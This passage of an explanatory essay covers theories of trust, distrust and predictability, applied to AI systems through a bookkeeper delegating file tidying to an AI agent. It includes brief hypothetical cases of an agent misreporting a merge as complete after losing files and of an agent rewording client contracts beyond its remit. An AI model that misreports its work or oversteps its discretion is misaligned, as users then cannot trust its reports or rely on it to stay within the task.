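# Trust and distrust between humans and AI: predictability in fiction and in reality

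## What trust, distrust and predictability mean

Trust is the attitude of someone who relies on another party, despite the risk of loss, because they expect that party to act as hoped. Philosophers, psychologists and sociologists developed most of their theories of trust for relations between people. Researchers later applied these theories to automated machines, and then to AI systems that converse, give advice and act on a person's behalf. Whether people trust such systems, and whether they should, depends a good deal on how well anyone can predict what the systems will do. Stories about robots and thinking computers have centred on the same problem since the 1920s.

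### Trust and risk

Suppose a bookkeeper, Ines, keeps eight years of client records on her laptop. She installs an AI agent, which is an AI system that uses tools to take actions such as running code or sending messages. She asks it to tidy the records folder by renaming files, merging duplicates and clearing out old drafts, and then goes to lunch.

Ines is now vulnerable, in the sense that she will suffer a loss if the agent does not behave as she expects. If she accepts this vulnerability because she expects the agent to act as she hopes, she trusts it. This is close to the usual definitions. According to *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), psychologists most often define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, and some add that one must expect the party to perform a particular action. There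 is disagreement about what else trust requires.

Trust requires risk. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) sets two conditions. The person must see some outcome of dealing with the system as undesirable, and must think that outcome possible but not certain. In the paper's example, a loan officer can trust an AI credit score only if a default would be harmful and the officer understands that the score might be wrong. If Ines has given the agent a spare copy of her folder, she does not mind what happens to it, so the question of trust does not arise. For the same reason, an experiment that asks people whether they trust a model on a task with nothing at stake does not measure trust.

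A guarantee would also remove the need for trust, as Carolyn McLeod points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*. Supervision reduces that need gradually. Ines could make the agent ask before each deletion, but past some point, the more she monitors and constrains it, the less she trusts it. Trust's link to risk raises a puzzle, because someone who really expects the agent to behave should not feel exposed at all. McLeod answers, following the philosopher Richard Holton, that depending on something only requires planning as if it will happen. Ines can plan her afternoon as if the agent will tidy the folder and still doubt that it will.

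### Reliance and trustworthiness

Holton's point concerns reliance, which means acting on the assumption that something will work, whatever one feels about it. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the stock examples of chairs and the weather. Most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus something more. They find a sign of this addition in how people react to failure, since people feel disappointed when an alarm clock breaks but betrayed when a friend breaks a promise.

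Some philosophers conclude that people can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it. Jacovi and colleagues keep the word "trust" because people attribute intentions to AI models, rightly or wrongly. Everett and colleagues cite a preprint whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This is evidence about how people think and speak, but it doesn't settle whether they are mistaken.

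Trustworthiness is what makes trust in a system justified. Trust is Ines's attitude and trustworthiness is a fact about the agent, so either can exist without the other. Jacovi and colleagues call a system trustworthy if it can do what the user trusts it to do (the "contract"), and they consider trust warranted only if that capability causes it. They propose testing this by making the model worse and seeing whether trust falls. If Ines trusts the agent because its window looks polished, making the agent worse without changing the window would not reduce her trust. Her trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the agent is excellent and never fails her.

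Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with a system's actual performance on each task. Over-trust means trusting a system more than its behaviour justifies, and under-trust means trusting it less.

### Distrust

Now suppose Ines decides against the agent. If she refuses to make herself vulnerable to it because she expects it may act harmfully, she distrusts it. Her neighbour, who has never heard of the agent, does not trust it either, but he has no such expectation, so he does not distrust it. Jacovi and colleagues distinguish distrust from an absence of trust by whether the person holds such a belief.

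Philosophers call trust and distrust contraries rather than contradictories because they cannot both hold about the same matter, but both can be absent. In *Trust and Distrust* (2020), Jason D'Cruz gives the example of his colleagues, whom he neither trusts nor distrusts on financial planning. A person can also decline to rely on someone without distrusting them. D'Cruz cites Katherine Hawley's example that she does not count on her colleagues to buy her champagne next Friday, but it would be wrong, even offensive, to say that she distrusts them over it.

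Paul Faulkner thinks lost trust always turns into distrust, at least where people had taken the trust for granted. D'Cruz replies that someone might learn that a person with a perfect track record had no feasible option but to be reliable. The track record would then no longer support trust, but it wouldn't give grounds for suspicion either. Ines would be in this position if she learned that the agent had deleted no records last month only because a setting blocked deletions.

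Distrust is often vaguer than trust about what will happen. A patient may distrust a doctor who seems inattentive, or too close to drug companies, without expecting any particular lapse. Distrust also tends to spread from one task to others. In D'Cruz's example, a homeowner suspects that a person offering to rewire the house does not know the limits of their own competence, and so distrusts them with the plumbing too. Similarly, if an agent reports a merge as complete after losing half the files, Ines has a reason to doubt its other reports.

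### One scale or two attitudes

A single scale from distrust to trust can have a neutral middle, indifference. Lewicki, McAllister and Bies (1998), in *Trust and distrust*, instead proposed that trust and distrust are two separate attitudes, so a person can have plenty of both toward the same party. David Schoorman and colleagues replied in 2007 that they could find no credible evidence for a separate concept of distrust. They held that trust is specific to a domain. Someone may trust a colleague to produce excellent research but dread the same colleague's presentations, and a single scale can account for this if it is applied to each task separately.

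In *Trust and distrust*, Saunders, Dietz and Thornhill tested the two views on employees of two British local authorities that were being reorganised. Each employee sorted 49 cards naming feelings, including "trusting" and "distrustful", by how strongly they felt each one. The researchers excluded eight people who had several different targets in mind, which left 56. Of these, 44 felt one of the two and not the other, 11 felt neither, and one felt both, though only to some extent. The near-absence of mixed feelings is evidence against Lewicki and colleagues' suggestion that the mixed state might be the most common one at work. The 11 who felt neither are evidence against treating a complete lack of trust as distrust. The sample is small, but the results fit D'Cruz's picture rather well.

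Questionnaire results suggest that trust and distrust of AI are two separate attitudes. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) showed 1,485 people videos of a chatbot and an automated vehicle, one performing well and the other failing, and had them fill in the field's most common trust questionnaire. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted the ratings better than a model with one factor. The two scores correlated at −0.70, much weaker than the correlation of about −0.95 that led the questionnaire's designers to assume a single scale.

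One reason for caution is that the distrust items are also the negatively worded ones, and Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that wording alone can make questionnaire items separate into two groups. Another is that even their better model missed one of their own limits for good fit. They give the example of a person who happily lets a chatbot write poems but double-checks every scientific reference it gives. Schoorman's reply about domains explains that case just as well.

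*Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) also separates trust from distrust. Its evidence is that people's trust in members of other groups correlated with their trust in AI, but not with how much risk they perceived in it. Perceived risk is a doubtful measure of distrust, though, because trusting something requires perceiving some risk in it.

On balance, a person can trust an agent with a given task, distrust it, or do neither, and there is little sign that people do both at once. People commonly trust an agent with some tasks and distrust it with others. Ines, for example, may trust the agent to rename files but distrust it with deleting them.

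### Four things "predictable" can mean

When Ines trusts the agent she makes a forecast, and the forecast can be about different things.

| What Ines can foretell | In the tidying job | What may still surprise her |
|---|---|---|
| The exact act | Which command the agent will run next, and on which file | Whether all the commands together do what she wanted |
| The kind of act | The agent will rename and merge, and will touch nothing outside the folder | Which names it picks |
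| The result | She will come back to a tidy folder with every record intact | How the agent got there |
| The aim | The agent will work toward the tidy folder she asked for | Whether it is competent enough to produce one |

A simple script's exact actions are predictable, while an agent may take a different route every time and still produce dependable results. People who have never studied the subject notice this difference. One online worker interviewed for *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) would not trust a system that behaved randomly unless the randomness was "controlled", as when a program picks at random from a set of pictures. The kind of thing such a program does is predictable, but its exact choice is not.

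Predicting when a model will be right is also different from knowing how often it is right. Jacovi and colleagues compare two models that are each right half the time. The first guesses, while the second is more likely to be right about some groups of loan applicants than about others. A user who knows this pattern can tell when to rely on the second model's answer.

The agent's aim is the most useful thing to know and the hardest to observe. If Ines knew it, she could forecast what the agent would do in situations where she had never seen it, such as when a file is damaged or two instructions conflict. But she has to infer the aim from behaviour, and it is not obvious whose aim it would be. John Lee and Katrina See, whose definition of trust Scharowski and colleagues adopt, list grounds for trusting a machine that include what it does, how it works and why someone developed it. The last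 is the developers' purpose. Jacovi and colleagues deny that an AI system has any real intent. For forecasting, an aim can be the goal that best explains what the system does.

Predictability in any of these senses is not by itself a reason for trust. Ines could predict everything about a program that wipes the disk every Friday. To trust the agent, she needs to be able to predict that it will behave as she hopes.

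### Feeling able to predict

Schuff and colleagues use the term "perceived system predictability" for how well people feel they can predict a system's behaviour, and they divide it into three facets. They found that this feeling can differ from how well people actually predict the behaviour.

The epistemic facet is whether the user has seen enough of the system. Ines has not on her first day with the agent, and watching it for longer would help. The aleatory facet is whether the system itself is regular. A person who knows everything about how a die works still cannot predict the next roll, however many rolls they watch. Ines has the same problem if the agent merges two files on Monday and, by chance, keeps an identical pair separate on Tuesday. The effective facet is whether she can tell what the agent will do. In statistics, epistemic and aleatory uncertainty add up to the total, but Schuff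 and colleagues argue that in the feeling of predictability, the effective facet takes in more than the other two combined.

Their questionnaire has six statements, two for each facet, which users rate from 1 to 7. One epistemic statement is "I observed enough system responses to predict how the system behaves." For the effective facet, users rate whether they can tell which responses the system will likely give. For the aleatory facet, they rate whether the system's behaviour has a consistent pattern and whether they can tell the reasons for its decisions. The second of these fits the facet less well, because it sounds closer to understanding than to regularity.

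The researchers tested the questionnaire by showing 200 people examples of an invented system that sorted coloured shapes into two classes. They varied how many examples people saw and how consistent the system was. Scores on the three facets correlated at about 0.9, and a model with one factor fitted the answers roughly as well as a model with three, so users barely distinguish between the facets when they answer. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. More experience can make up for a lack of observations, but only changing the system can fix irregularity. The statements concern responses and patterns, so a user could give the agent the highest score without knowing whether its aims matched their own.

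### Three positions on trust

The predictability view is that trusting someone means expecting their behaviour to be predictable in the ways that matter to you. Such trust lowers the need to guard against them and makes lasting bonds possible. The goodwill or commitment view is that this expectation is only reliance unless you also count on the other party's goodwill or on a commitment they have made. The incentives view is that incentives and binding commitments must come before trust, because it is unwise to expect good behaviour from a party that would gain by behaving badly.

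On the predictability view, Ines could trust an agent that was perfectly regular but wholly indifferent to her. On the goodwill view, she could only rely on it. Months of careful work would entitle her to expect more of the same on the predictability view, but not on the incentives view if nothing would stop the agent from acting differently tomorrow. Safeguards that force an agent to behave well give her a reason to trust it on the incentives view, but not on the goodwill view.

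## The view that trust is an expectation of predictable behaviour

The sociologist Niklas Luhmann built his theory of trust on the fact that people can never prepare for everything that might happen to them. In *Trust and Power* (current English edition 2017; part on trust first published in German in 1968), he observes that the future holds far more possibilities than can ever come about. Anyone who tried to consider them all would never get round to doing anything. By trusting, people set most of these possibilities aside and so "prune the future so as to measure up to the present". Luhmann calls this the reduction of complexity.

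While Ines is at lunch, her AI agent could delete a client's tax return or email the records to a stranger. If she trusts it, she doesn't plan for either and can get on with her day, even though she still doesn't know what will happen.

Luhmann defines trust most broadly as counting on one's own expectations. In *Characteristics of the Concept of Trust in Educational Relationships*, Yokoi points out that this covers more than people, since someone can trust a particular teacher and also trust the school to run properly. The definition applies equally well to machines.

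In a later essay, *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (2000), Luhmann separates trust from confidence. People have confidence when they consider no alternative, as when they leave the house each morning without a weapon. They trust when they choose an option knowing that someone could let them down, as when they leave a new babysitter alone in the apartment. After a disappointment, the confident person blames the outside world, while the trusting person regrets their own choice. By this test Ines trusts the agent, but her clients, who have never wondered how she files their records, only have confidence. If she asked them whether they would prefer her to file by hand, their confidence would have to become trust or distrust.

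Luhmann adds that trust is possible only where the potential damage is greater than the advantage sought. Otherwise, he thinks, ordinary calculation would be enough. Other writers in this tradition see trust itself as a calculation.

### Trust as a probability

The sociologist Diego Gambetta gave the best-known definition of this kind in his 1988 essay *Can We Trust Trust?* He defines trust as a level of subjective probability, meaning how strongly a person believes that someone else will perform a particular action. The person forms this belief before they can monitor the action, and it affects what they do. When we say we trust someone, we mean that the probability is high enough for us to consider cooperating with them.

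In *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Chen (2021) expresses this view as a threshold. A person trusts if the probability they assign to the hoped-for action (m) is at least the lowest probability they would accept (n). On this scale, 1 is complete trust, 0 is complete distrust and 0.5 is uncertainty. On this account, a person trusts an AI system if they are willing to risk using it because they think it likely enough to do a particular thing for a particular goal. Chen notes that the account makes no fundamental distinction between a reliable person and a reliable machine.

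Economists have a similar conception of trust. Furlong writes in *The Conceptualization of 'Trust' in Economic Thought* that they assume people estimate the probabilities of what others will do and want to spend as little as possible on gathering information. This is close to Luhmann's idea that trust saves people from thinking through every possibility.

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) object in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* that trust is a structure of beliefs and goals, and that the person who trusts needs a theory of the other party's mind. Ines might put the agent's chance of success at 0.9 whether she thinks it misreads badly scanned labels or sometimes skips steps to finish sooner, but better scans would help only in the first case. A defender of the probability account can accept this, because Ines still needs the number to decide whether to hand over the job.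 Her beliefs about the agent explain where the number comes from and when she should revise it.

Gambetta's definition doesn't fix how high the threshold should be. James Coleman, in *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990), derived it from what the person stands to gain and lose. Suppose that trusting brings a gain G if the other party behaves as hoped, which has probability p, and a loss L if not. Refusing brings nothing. Trusting is then worthwhile on average if pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which Coleman wrote as

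p/(1 − p) > L/G.

The left side is the odds that the other party will behave as hoped. If the loss is three times the gain, the odds must be better than three to one, so p must exceed 0.75. Luhmann requires the damage to be greater than the advantage, so L/G is above 1 and the threshold for p is above one half. Coleman's formula therefore covers the only cases Luhmann counts as trust, although Luhmann would deny that people in those cases are just calculating.

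### When checking is worth the cost

Coleman's condition compares trusting with refusing. Ines has a third option, which is to let the agent do the job and then check its work. Suppose that the agent saves her one hour if the job goes well and costs her 20 hours of reconstruction if it fails. A check takes half an hour and catches every failure before it does any damage. Her average gain in hours is then

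- 0 if she refuses,
- p − 0.5 if she delegates and checks,
- p − 20(1 − p) if she delegates without checking.

| Chance of success | Refuse | Delegate and check | Delegate unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | −0.10 | −11.60 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.20 | −5.30 |
| 0.96 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.79 |

Refusing is best when p is below 0.5, checking is best between 0.5 and 0.975, and delegating without checking is best above 0.975. If she couldn't check, she should delegate under Coleman's condition once p passed 20/21, or about 0.952. Being able to check therefore lets her use a much less reliable agent, but it also raises the reliability an agent needs before she should stop checking it, so she should still check the work of an agent at 0.96 even though it meets Coleman's condition.

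She should check whenever the expected loss from an uncaught failure, 20(1 − p), is greater than the half hour the check takes. The hour she saves doesn't affect this decision. A quicker check would widen the middle range at both ends. If a check took more than about 57 minutes, the middle range would disappear, leaving only Coleman's choice between trusting and refusing. If the half-hour check caught only nine failures in ten, she would need a chance of success above 0.83 before using the agent, but she could stop checking at about 0.972, nearly the same point as before.

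When Ines checks the agent's work, she can lose at most half an hour, so she is barely vulnerable to it. She fully trusts it only when she delegates without checking, and by then she expects it to fail in fewer than one job in 40. She might arrive at this expectation using Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule. With no information, she would put the chance of success at one half, and after s successes and no failures, at (s + 1)/(s + 2). By this rule, delegating with checks is worthwhile after the first success, and she can stop checking after 39 successes in a row. The rule assumes that the next job will be like the earlier ones.

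### From couples to machines

*Trust in Close Relationships* (1985), by the psychologists John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna, describes predictability as the first of three stages in the development of trust. At this stage, a person expects a partner who has behaved consistently to keep doing so. The second stage is dependability. After some occasions on which the partner could have let them down but did not, the person starts to judge the partner's character rather than separate acts. The last stage is faith, which is confidence about situations the couple have never faced, such as serious illness.

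On the predictability view, a person feels able to predict more about their partner at each of these stages. They first predict particular acts, then kinds of conduct, and finally the partner's aims, which let them form expectations about new situations. Other theorists interpret dependability and faith as beliefs about the partner's goodwill, which they don't think prediction can replace.

Bonnie Muir applied the stages to machines in 1987. She combined them with the sociologist Bernard Barber's list of what people expect when they trust: that the natural and moral order will continue, that people are competent in their roles, and that those with a duty to others will put the others' interests first. Muir proposed that an operator would first judge a machine's predictability, then its dependability, and finally come to have faith in it.

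In 1996 she and Neville Moray tested these ideas on people running a simulated milk pasteurisation plant with an automatic pump. The more the operators trusted the pump, the less they monitored it. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, even when it made no difference to the plant's output. However, the stages came in the opposite order, with faith mattering most at the beginning and predictability only later. This makes sense if operators have to rely on the designers' word about a new machine until they have seen it work, whereas people have no such assurance about a new partner.

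John Lee and Katrina See drew on this work in their 2004 review, *Trust in Automation*. They argued that trust in a machine can start from its performance, its process or its purpose, depending on which a person learns about first. They also cited evidence that a small fault with unpredictable effects can reduce trust more than a large but constant one. This directly supports the predictability view, since operators can allow for a pump that always delivers too little but can do little about one that is wrong by a different amount each time.

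### Trust in a contract

A system with constant faults can be usefully predictable without being good. The half-right credit model described by Jacovi and colleagues illustrates the same point for accuracy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model assesses 100 salaried and 100 self-employed loan applicants. It correctly assesses 90 of the salaried applicants and 10 of the self-employed, so it is right half the time overall.

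A loan officer who knows only the model's overall accuracy has even odds that it is right about any applicant. By Coleman's condition, the officer should follow the model only when the possible loss is smaller than the gain. Explaining the pattern doesn't improve the model, but the officer then knows that the odds are nine to one for salaried applicants. For them, the officer can follow the model wherever the loss is less than nine times the gain. For the self-employed, the officer can ignore the model or even do the opposite of what it recommends. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct means having access to the patterns that separate its correct cases from its incorrect ones.

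People trust AI systems with more than correctness. Jacovi and colleagues borrow the idea of a contract from the philosophers Katherine Hawley and Jonathan Tallant, and argue that all trust in AI is trust that a system will keep to some contract, explicit or implicit. They suggest the European Commission's requirements for trustworthy AI, such as privacy and non-discrimination, as a source of useful contracts. The contract also depends on context, since a medical classifier may do well on samples like those in its training data and badly on samples with rare features. They quote the psychologist Robert Hoffman, who was sure his word processor would handle simple documents well and equally sure it would crash on long ones.

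If trust is an expectation that behaviour will be predictable "in the ways that matter to you", someone has to specify those ways, and a contract does so. For example, Ines's contract with her agent might be that every client record survives, in which case she has no reason to care which file it opens first. Jacovi and colleagues also chose the word "contract" because it implies an obligation on the developer, which brings their account close to the view that trust requires a commitment.

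"Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence" distinguishes two sources of the expectation that a system will keep its contract. Intrinsic trust comes from the system's reasoning, as when a patient trusts a doctor who cites respectable studies. The person must understand how the system actually reaches its decisions, and the process must match their idea of good reasoning. Someone with no idea how an expert would approach the task will not have intrinsic trust in a simple decision tree, however easy it is to read. Extrinsic trust comes from the system's behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. Extrinsic trust depends on whether past cases resemble future ones.

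Jacovi and colleagues point out that people trust a system in order to anticipate what it will do, but may trust it and still fail to anticipate it. Any version of the predictability view therefore has to treat trust as an expectation that someone will act in a certain way, which may be wrong, rather than as the ability to predict them.

### From expectation to attachment

Together, these accounts describe how an expectation might grow into a lasting relationship. The process starts with regular behaviour, as when Ines's agent names her files in the same pattern for several weeks and leaves everything else alone. As her expectation becomes firmer, she guards against the agent less, first comparing every file with a backup, then checking a sample, and finally only glancing at the log. Muir and Moray's operators similarly monitored the pump less when they trusted it.

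People who guard less against a partner can do more with them. Ines no longer spends the half hour on checks, so she gives the agent her invoices and then her correspondence. Luhmann describes the same effect across a whole society, where people who lack trust do not save or invest, and can do less if trustworthy partners are hard to find. The new tasks also give Ines new evidence about the agent, because it handles situations that never came up in the records folder.

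Finally, on the predictability view, a person who lowers their guard can form a bond, meaning an attachment in which they value the relationship and not only its services. Someone who is always watching for harm has little attention left for anything else about the other party. A lowered guard does not guarantee attachment, however. Ines might go 20 years without checking a spreadsheet formula and never grow fond of it. Whether people become attached to AI systems in this way is an empirical question.

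Giving the agent more jobs does not necessarily give Ines more evidence of its reliability, because she looks closely at fewer of them. If it loses a record in March, she may not find out until a client asks for it the following January. In the meantime, every apparently successful job makes her more confident. The process therefore works only if failures become apparent without checking or if she continues to check some of the work.

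People can also lose trust much faster than they build it. Luhmann notes that trust can collapse suddenly when people learn of a single event that contradicts it, such as a scientist falsifying data to get spectacular results.

### When developers adapt to their users

Ines's calculations treat the agent's reliability as fixed, but developers can respond to how closely their customers check. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models this response and defines trust as a choice to monitor less. One advantage of this definition is that an observer can measure trust, for instance by recording how often someone verifies a chatbot's answers. A drawback is that a user who never checks because they have never thought about it counts as fully trusting, although they have formed no expectation.

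In the model, a user and a developer interact for ten rounds. The developer provides either a safe system, which costs it extra, or an unsafe one, which exposes it to a penalty. Some users always adopt the system and some never do. Others check every round and stop adopting if the developer was unsafe in the round before. Trusting users start the same way, but after three safe rounds in a row they adopt unconditionally and check only a quarter of the time. Distrustful users do too, but after three unsafe rounds in a row they refuse unconditionally and check only a quarter of the time, in case the developer has changed. Over many games, users and developers copy whichever strategies bring their own group the most benefit.

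Trust reduces the effort a user spends on checking. When the developer is safe, a trusting user checks 4.75 times on average over the ten rounds, instead of ten times.

The payoffs also show why a few vigilant users matter so much. In one set of simulations, the developer earns 4 per round from each user who adopts, safety costs it 0.5 and the penalty for an unsafe system is only 0.1. From a user who never checks, an unsafe developer makes 3.9 and a safe one 3.5. A user who checks abandons the unsafe developer after one round, which reduces its average to 0.39. If every user either checks or always adopts, these figures imply that safety is more profitable when slightly more than 11% of users check. But when all developers are safe, users who never check do best, because they benefit from other users' checks without giving up any of their own payoff. As more users stop checking, unsafe systems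 become profitable again.

The outcome depended on the cost of checking. When a check cost little, distrustful users became the most common type and developers converged on safe systems, even though the penalty was only a fifth of the cost of safety. When a check cost 0.5, an eighth of what a user gains from a safe system, the two populations cycled. Users checked less, fewer developers built safe systems, and then users who checked became more common again. When a check cost 1, most users at first adopted without checking, developers exploited them, and adoption collapsed.

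Bashir and colleagues identify three simple states in which the populations can settle:

- Nobody adopts and developers are unsafe. This state is stable if unsafe systems do users more harm than good.
- Everyone adopts and developers are unsafe. This is stable if users still get some benefit from unsafe systems and the penalty is less than the cost of safety.
- Everyone adopts and developers are safe. This is stable only if the penalty is greater than the cost of safety.

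The trusting and distrustful strategies do not change which of these states are possible, but they affect which one the populations reach. In further simulations, users and developers learned by trial and error instead of copying each other. Safe development then survived higher checking costs, because experimentation kept some vigilant users in the population. With enough experimentation, 56% of developers still built safe systems when a check cost 2, half of a user's gain from a safe system.

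These results support the claim that trust saves resources and lets people do more together, provided that some checking continues. But the model assumes that past behaviour reliably predicts future behaviour. Each developer is either safe in all ten rounds or unsafe in all ten, so three safe rounds guarantee seven more. This excludes developers who behave safely until users check less and then become unsafe, which is the danger that worries people who put incentives before trust. Bashir and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications, including representing regulators only by a fixed penalty and leaving out unequal access to information about incidents.

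### What practitioners mean by "trustworthy"

Software practitioners tend to describe trustworthiness in terms of predictability. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, in fields that included telecoms, defence, banking and aviation. The interviewees largely agreed that a trustworthy system does its job every time and does nothing extra. "The outcome of an action needs to be predictable," said one who works on defence surveillance. He wanted a slightly different input to produce a slightly different output, and he did not want the system to contact a secret server. He could accept a language model that varied its wording as long as the facts were right.

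A development lead at a company that plans airline crews described the problem of "8 out of 10 correct". Even if most of a system's outputs are right, he could not treat it as trustworthy without some way of telling which ones are wrong. Without that, a user has to check all ten outputs to find the two wrong ones, so 80% accuracy is of limited use. The loan officer had the same difficulty with a worse model.

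The sample was small, and Bosch and colleagues chose it for variety rather than to represent the industry. The interviewees were also talking about software at work, where people may care more about outcomes than goodwill. Several added requirements such as privacy, security, auditability and human oversight. Most of these can be written into a contract, but oversight is harder to include because people use it when they aren't ready to trust a system alone. One interviewee said that he did not trust AI at all and instead trusted human validation and quality gates.

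A consultant on autonomous underwater vehicles gave the account closest to the process described above. He said that engineers make a system more robust step by step, and as their confidence in it grows, they can gradually reduce human supervision. He also described a team that had extended a vehicle's autonomy without first repeating the controlled tests. After the third obstacle, the $5 million vehicle went off course and triggered its kill switch. The team had good reason to be confident in what the vehicle had done before, but they had extended that confidence to something it had never done.

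## The view that trust also needs goodwill or commitment

People can keep relying on someone they no longer trust. Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), imagines that somebody has poisoned food on the shelves of a local shop. Customers may have no choice but to keep buying there, and may even expect the food to be safe because the shop's new security guards will frighten off poisoners. But that expectation depends on would-be poisoners' fear, and Baier does not count it as trust.

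Baier thinks that to trust someone is to rely on their goodwill toward you, as distinct from their habits, their fear or their interest in something else. In a well-known story, Immanuel Kant took his daily walk so punctually that his neighbours set their clocks by it. In Baier's version, Kant sleeps in one day. A neighbour who had been using him as a clock might be disappointed, but Kant has not let the neighbour down, much less betrayed anyone. Yet the neighbours had a long record of his walks, a firm expectation and something to lose, which together meet every condition for trust on the predictability view.

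Goodwill is not enough either, because a trusted person must also stay within the discretion they were given. Baier analyses trust as a three-part relation, in which one person trusts another with something valued and leaves them some discretion in looking after it. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple to improve it has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kind the intention. Ines would have the same complaint if her agent finished tidying her records and then reworded her clients' contracts to improve them.

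Discretion also lets a surgeon or a plumber pass off careless work as an honest judgement that turned out badly. The client may then keep trusting them, which gives them the chance to do more harm.

### Betrayal and commitment

Richard Holton argued in 1994 that trust differs from mere reliance in the attitude of the person who trusts. In his view, people who trust treat the other party as a person who is responsible for what they do, and are ready to feel betrayed. He also pointed out that a confidence trickster relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim, so relying on goodwill isn't enough for trust.

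Holton's account has problems too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Karen Jones's objection that people sometimes fail by accident, and feeling betrayed is then the wrong response. Katherine Hawley objected that her partner might rely on her to cook dinner every night, and regard her as a responsible adult, without either of them treating this as a matter of trust.

Treating trust as a kind of reliance also raises a puzzle. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* points out that people rely on things for practical reasons, whereas trust does not respond to such reasons. You could accept £1,000 to rely on a colleague you doubt, but the money wouldn't make you trust them. Baier similarly noticed that most adults cannot accept the invitation "Trust me!" at will. The predictability view explains this easily, since nobody can form an expectation in exchange for money.

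Jones's own theory, from 1996, was that trust is optimism about another person's goodwill and competence, together with an expectation that they will be moved by the thought that you are counting on them. This expectation explains why trust can be unwelcome, since people may well mind being counted on even though few mind being thought kind. Jones later abandoned the theory. If goodwill means friendly feeling, people trust many strangers without assuming it. If it also includes conscientiousness and the like, it becomes a label for any positive motive.

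Hawley's account of trust doesn't depend on motives. Suppose a colleague always brings too much lunch because she is a bad judge of quantities, and you eat what she leaves. You rely on her, but you can't complain if she eats it all one day. Now suppose you regularly eat together, she tells you what she plans to bring tomorrow, and you say you're looking forward to it. She has made something like a commitment, and if she brings nothing, you could reasonably expect an apology. For Hawley, trusting her means believing that she has a commitment and will meet it. The commitment needn't be her reason for meeting it, and it may be implicit, unwelcome or simply part of a role.

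Andrew Kirton gives a counterexample to Hawley's view that trusting someone involves believing they have a commitment to act. A navy veteran whose ship had sunk was struggling in the water while the officers sat in lifeboats. He trusted the rescuers to ignore their duty to save officers first, and he felt betrayed when they followed it. Hawley could reply that rescuers also have a commitment to whoever is closest to drowning. But if commitments are that easy to find, believing that someone has one adds little to believing that they ought to act.

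Despite these disagreements, the theories share a structure that Viehoff (2023) calls "agent-centered". One party relies on another, and the reliance is based on some further attitude that suits relations between people.

### The predictable enemy

Expecting someone to act as you hope seems insufficient for trust. For example, a smuggler might cross a border every Thursday at four, when the officer who most wants to arrest him goes for tea. The smuggler is vulnerable to the officer, and both expects and hopes that he will leave his post. This case is harder for the predictability view than that of an enemy who predictably does harm, because the officer does what the smuggler wants. Yet if the officer stayed at his post one Thursday, he wouldn't be betraying anyone.

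One response is that there are two kinds of trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Paul Faulkner's distinction between predictive and affective trust. Predictive trust is relying on another party and believing they will do what they are relied on to do. Affective trust adds the belief that they ought to do it and will do it for that reason. People can betray only affective trust. On this view, the smuggler does trust the officer in the predictive sense, and part of the dispute is about what "trust" means.

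A better response is that the smuggler can predict very little, because he knows only one of the officer's habits. If the tea break moves, or the officer hears about the route, the smuggler should expect to be arrested. Someone who wished him well would be predictable across many more situations. The predictability view can therefore require that an expectation hold across the range of situations that matter, which would rule out trust in most enemies.

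Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, borrows from Nancy Potter the case of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. Ryan thinks the women can rely on him but do not trust him, even if this fear never lapses. Baier would agree, but Margaret Walker could say that they do trust him. In her view, to trust people is to expect them to act as they should, and she lists fear of penalties among the motives a trustworthy person may have. Hawley's theory also suggests that the women can trust him, because he has a commitment to treat his staff fairly and will meet it as long as his fear lasts.

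Goodwill does not easily explain some of Baier's own examples of trust. She says that soldiers who put out a white flag trust the enemy not to fire. It is hard to find much goodwill in that relationship, though she allows that it may be minimal. The convention about white flags, which both armies have reason to honour, explains the soldiers' trust more naturally. Commitment therefore accounts for trust between enemies better than goodwill does.

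### The surprising friend

A reader of Baier's paper suggested that a child sent to post an important letter has no discretion. She replied that in Washington the authorities seal mailboxes on Inauguration Day. The parent trusts the child to do something sensible if that happens, such as bringing the letter home instead of leaving it on the ledge, without having foreseen the sealed mailbox or what the child will do about it.

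Adult friends can be more surprising. Suppose Ines lends her flat to an old friend, Tomás, and comes home to find a hole in the kitchen ceiling. A pipe had burst above the cupboard where she keeps her paper records, and he cut through the plaster to reach the pipe. She would never have predicted the hole, but she might well have predicted that he would go to great lengths to save the records.

So trust does not require a prediction of particular acts. That refutes only the crudest form of the predictability view, because Ines still predicted Tomás's aim, and from that the result. Cases with no firm expectation at all are a more serious challenge. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car believing that the teenager may well abuse their trust, but hoping that being trusted will make the teenager more responsible in time. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. Ryan mentions amnesties and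 peace treaties, which people make with those who have already broken their word.

These cases show that people can trust someone without a good record. It is less clear that they can trust someone without expecting that person to do what they are trusted to do. Ryan makes confidence a condition of trust, and says he could not trust a friend who is always announcing wild plans to climb Everest with him. The parents are arguably acting as if they trusted so that they can trust later.

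### Ryan's argument that people cannot trust AI

In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published guidelines for "trustworthy AI", and applied the word to the technology as well as to the people behind it. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, called the idea "conceptual nonsense", according to *Keep Trusting*, because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Ryan set out a full argument for a similar conclusion:

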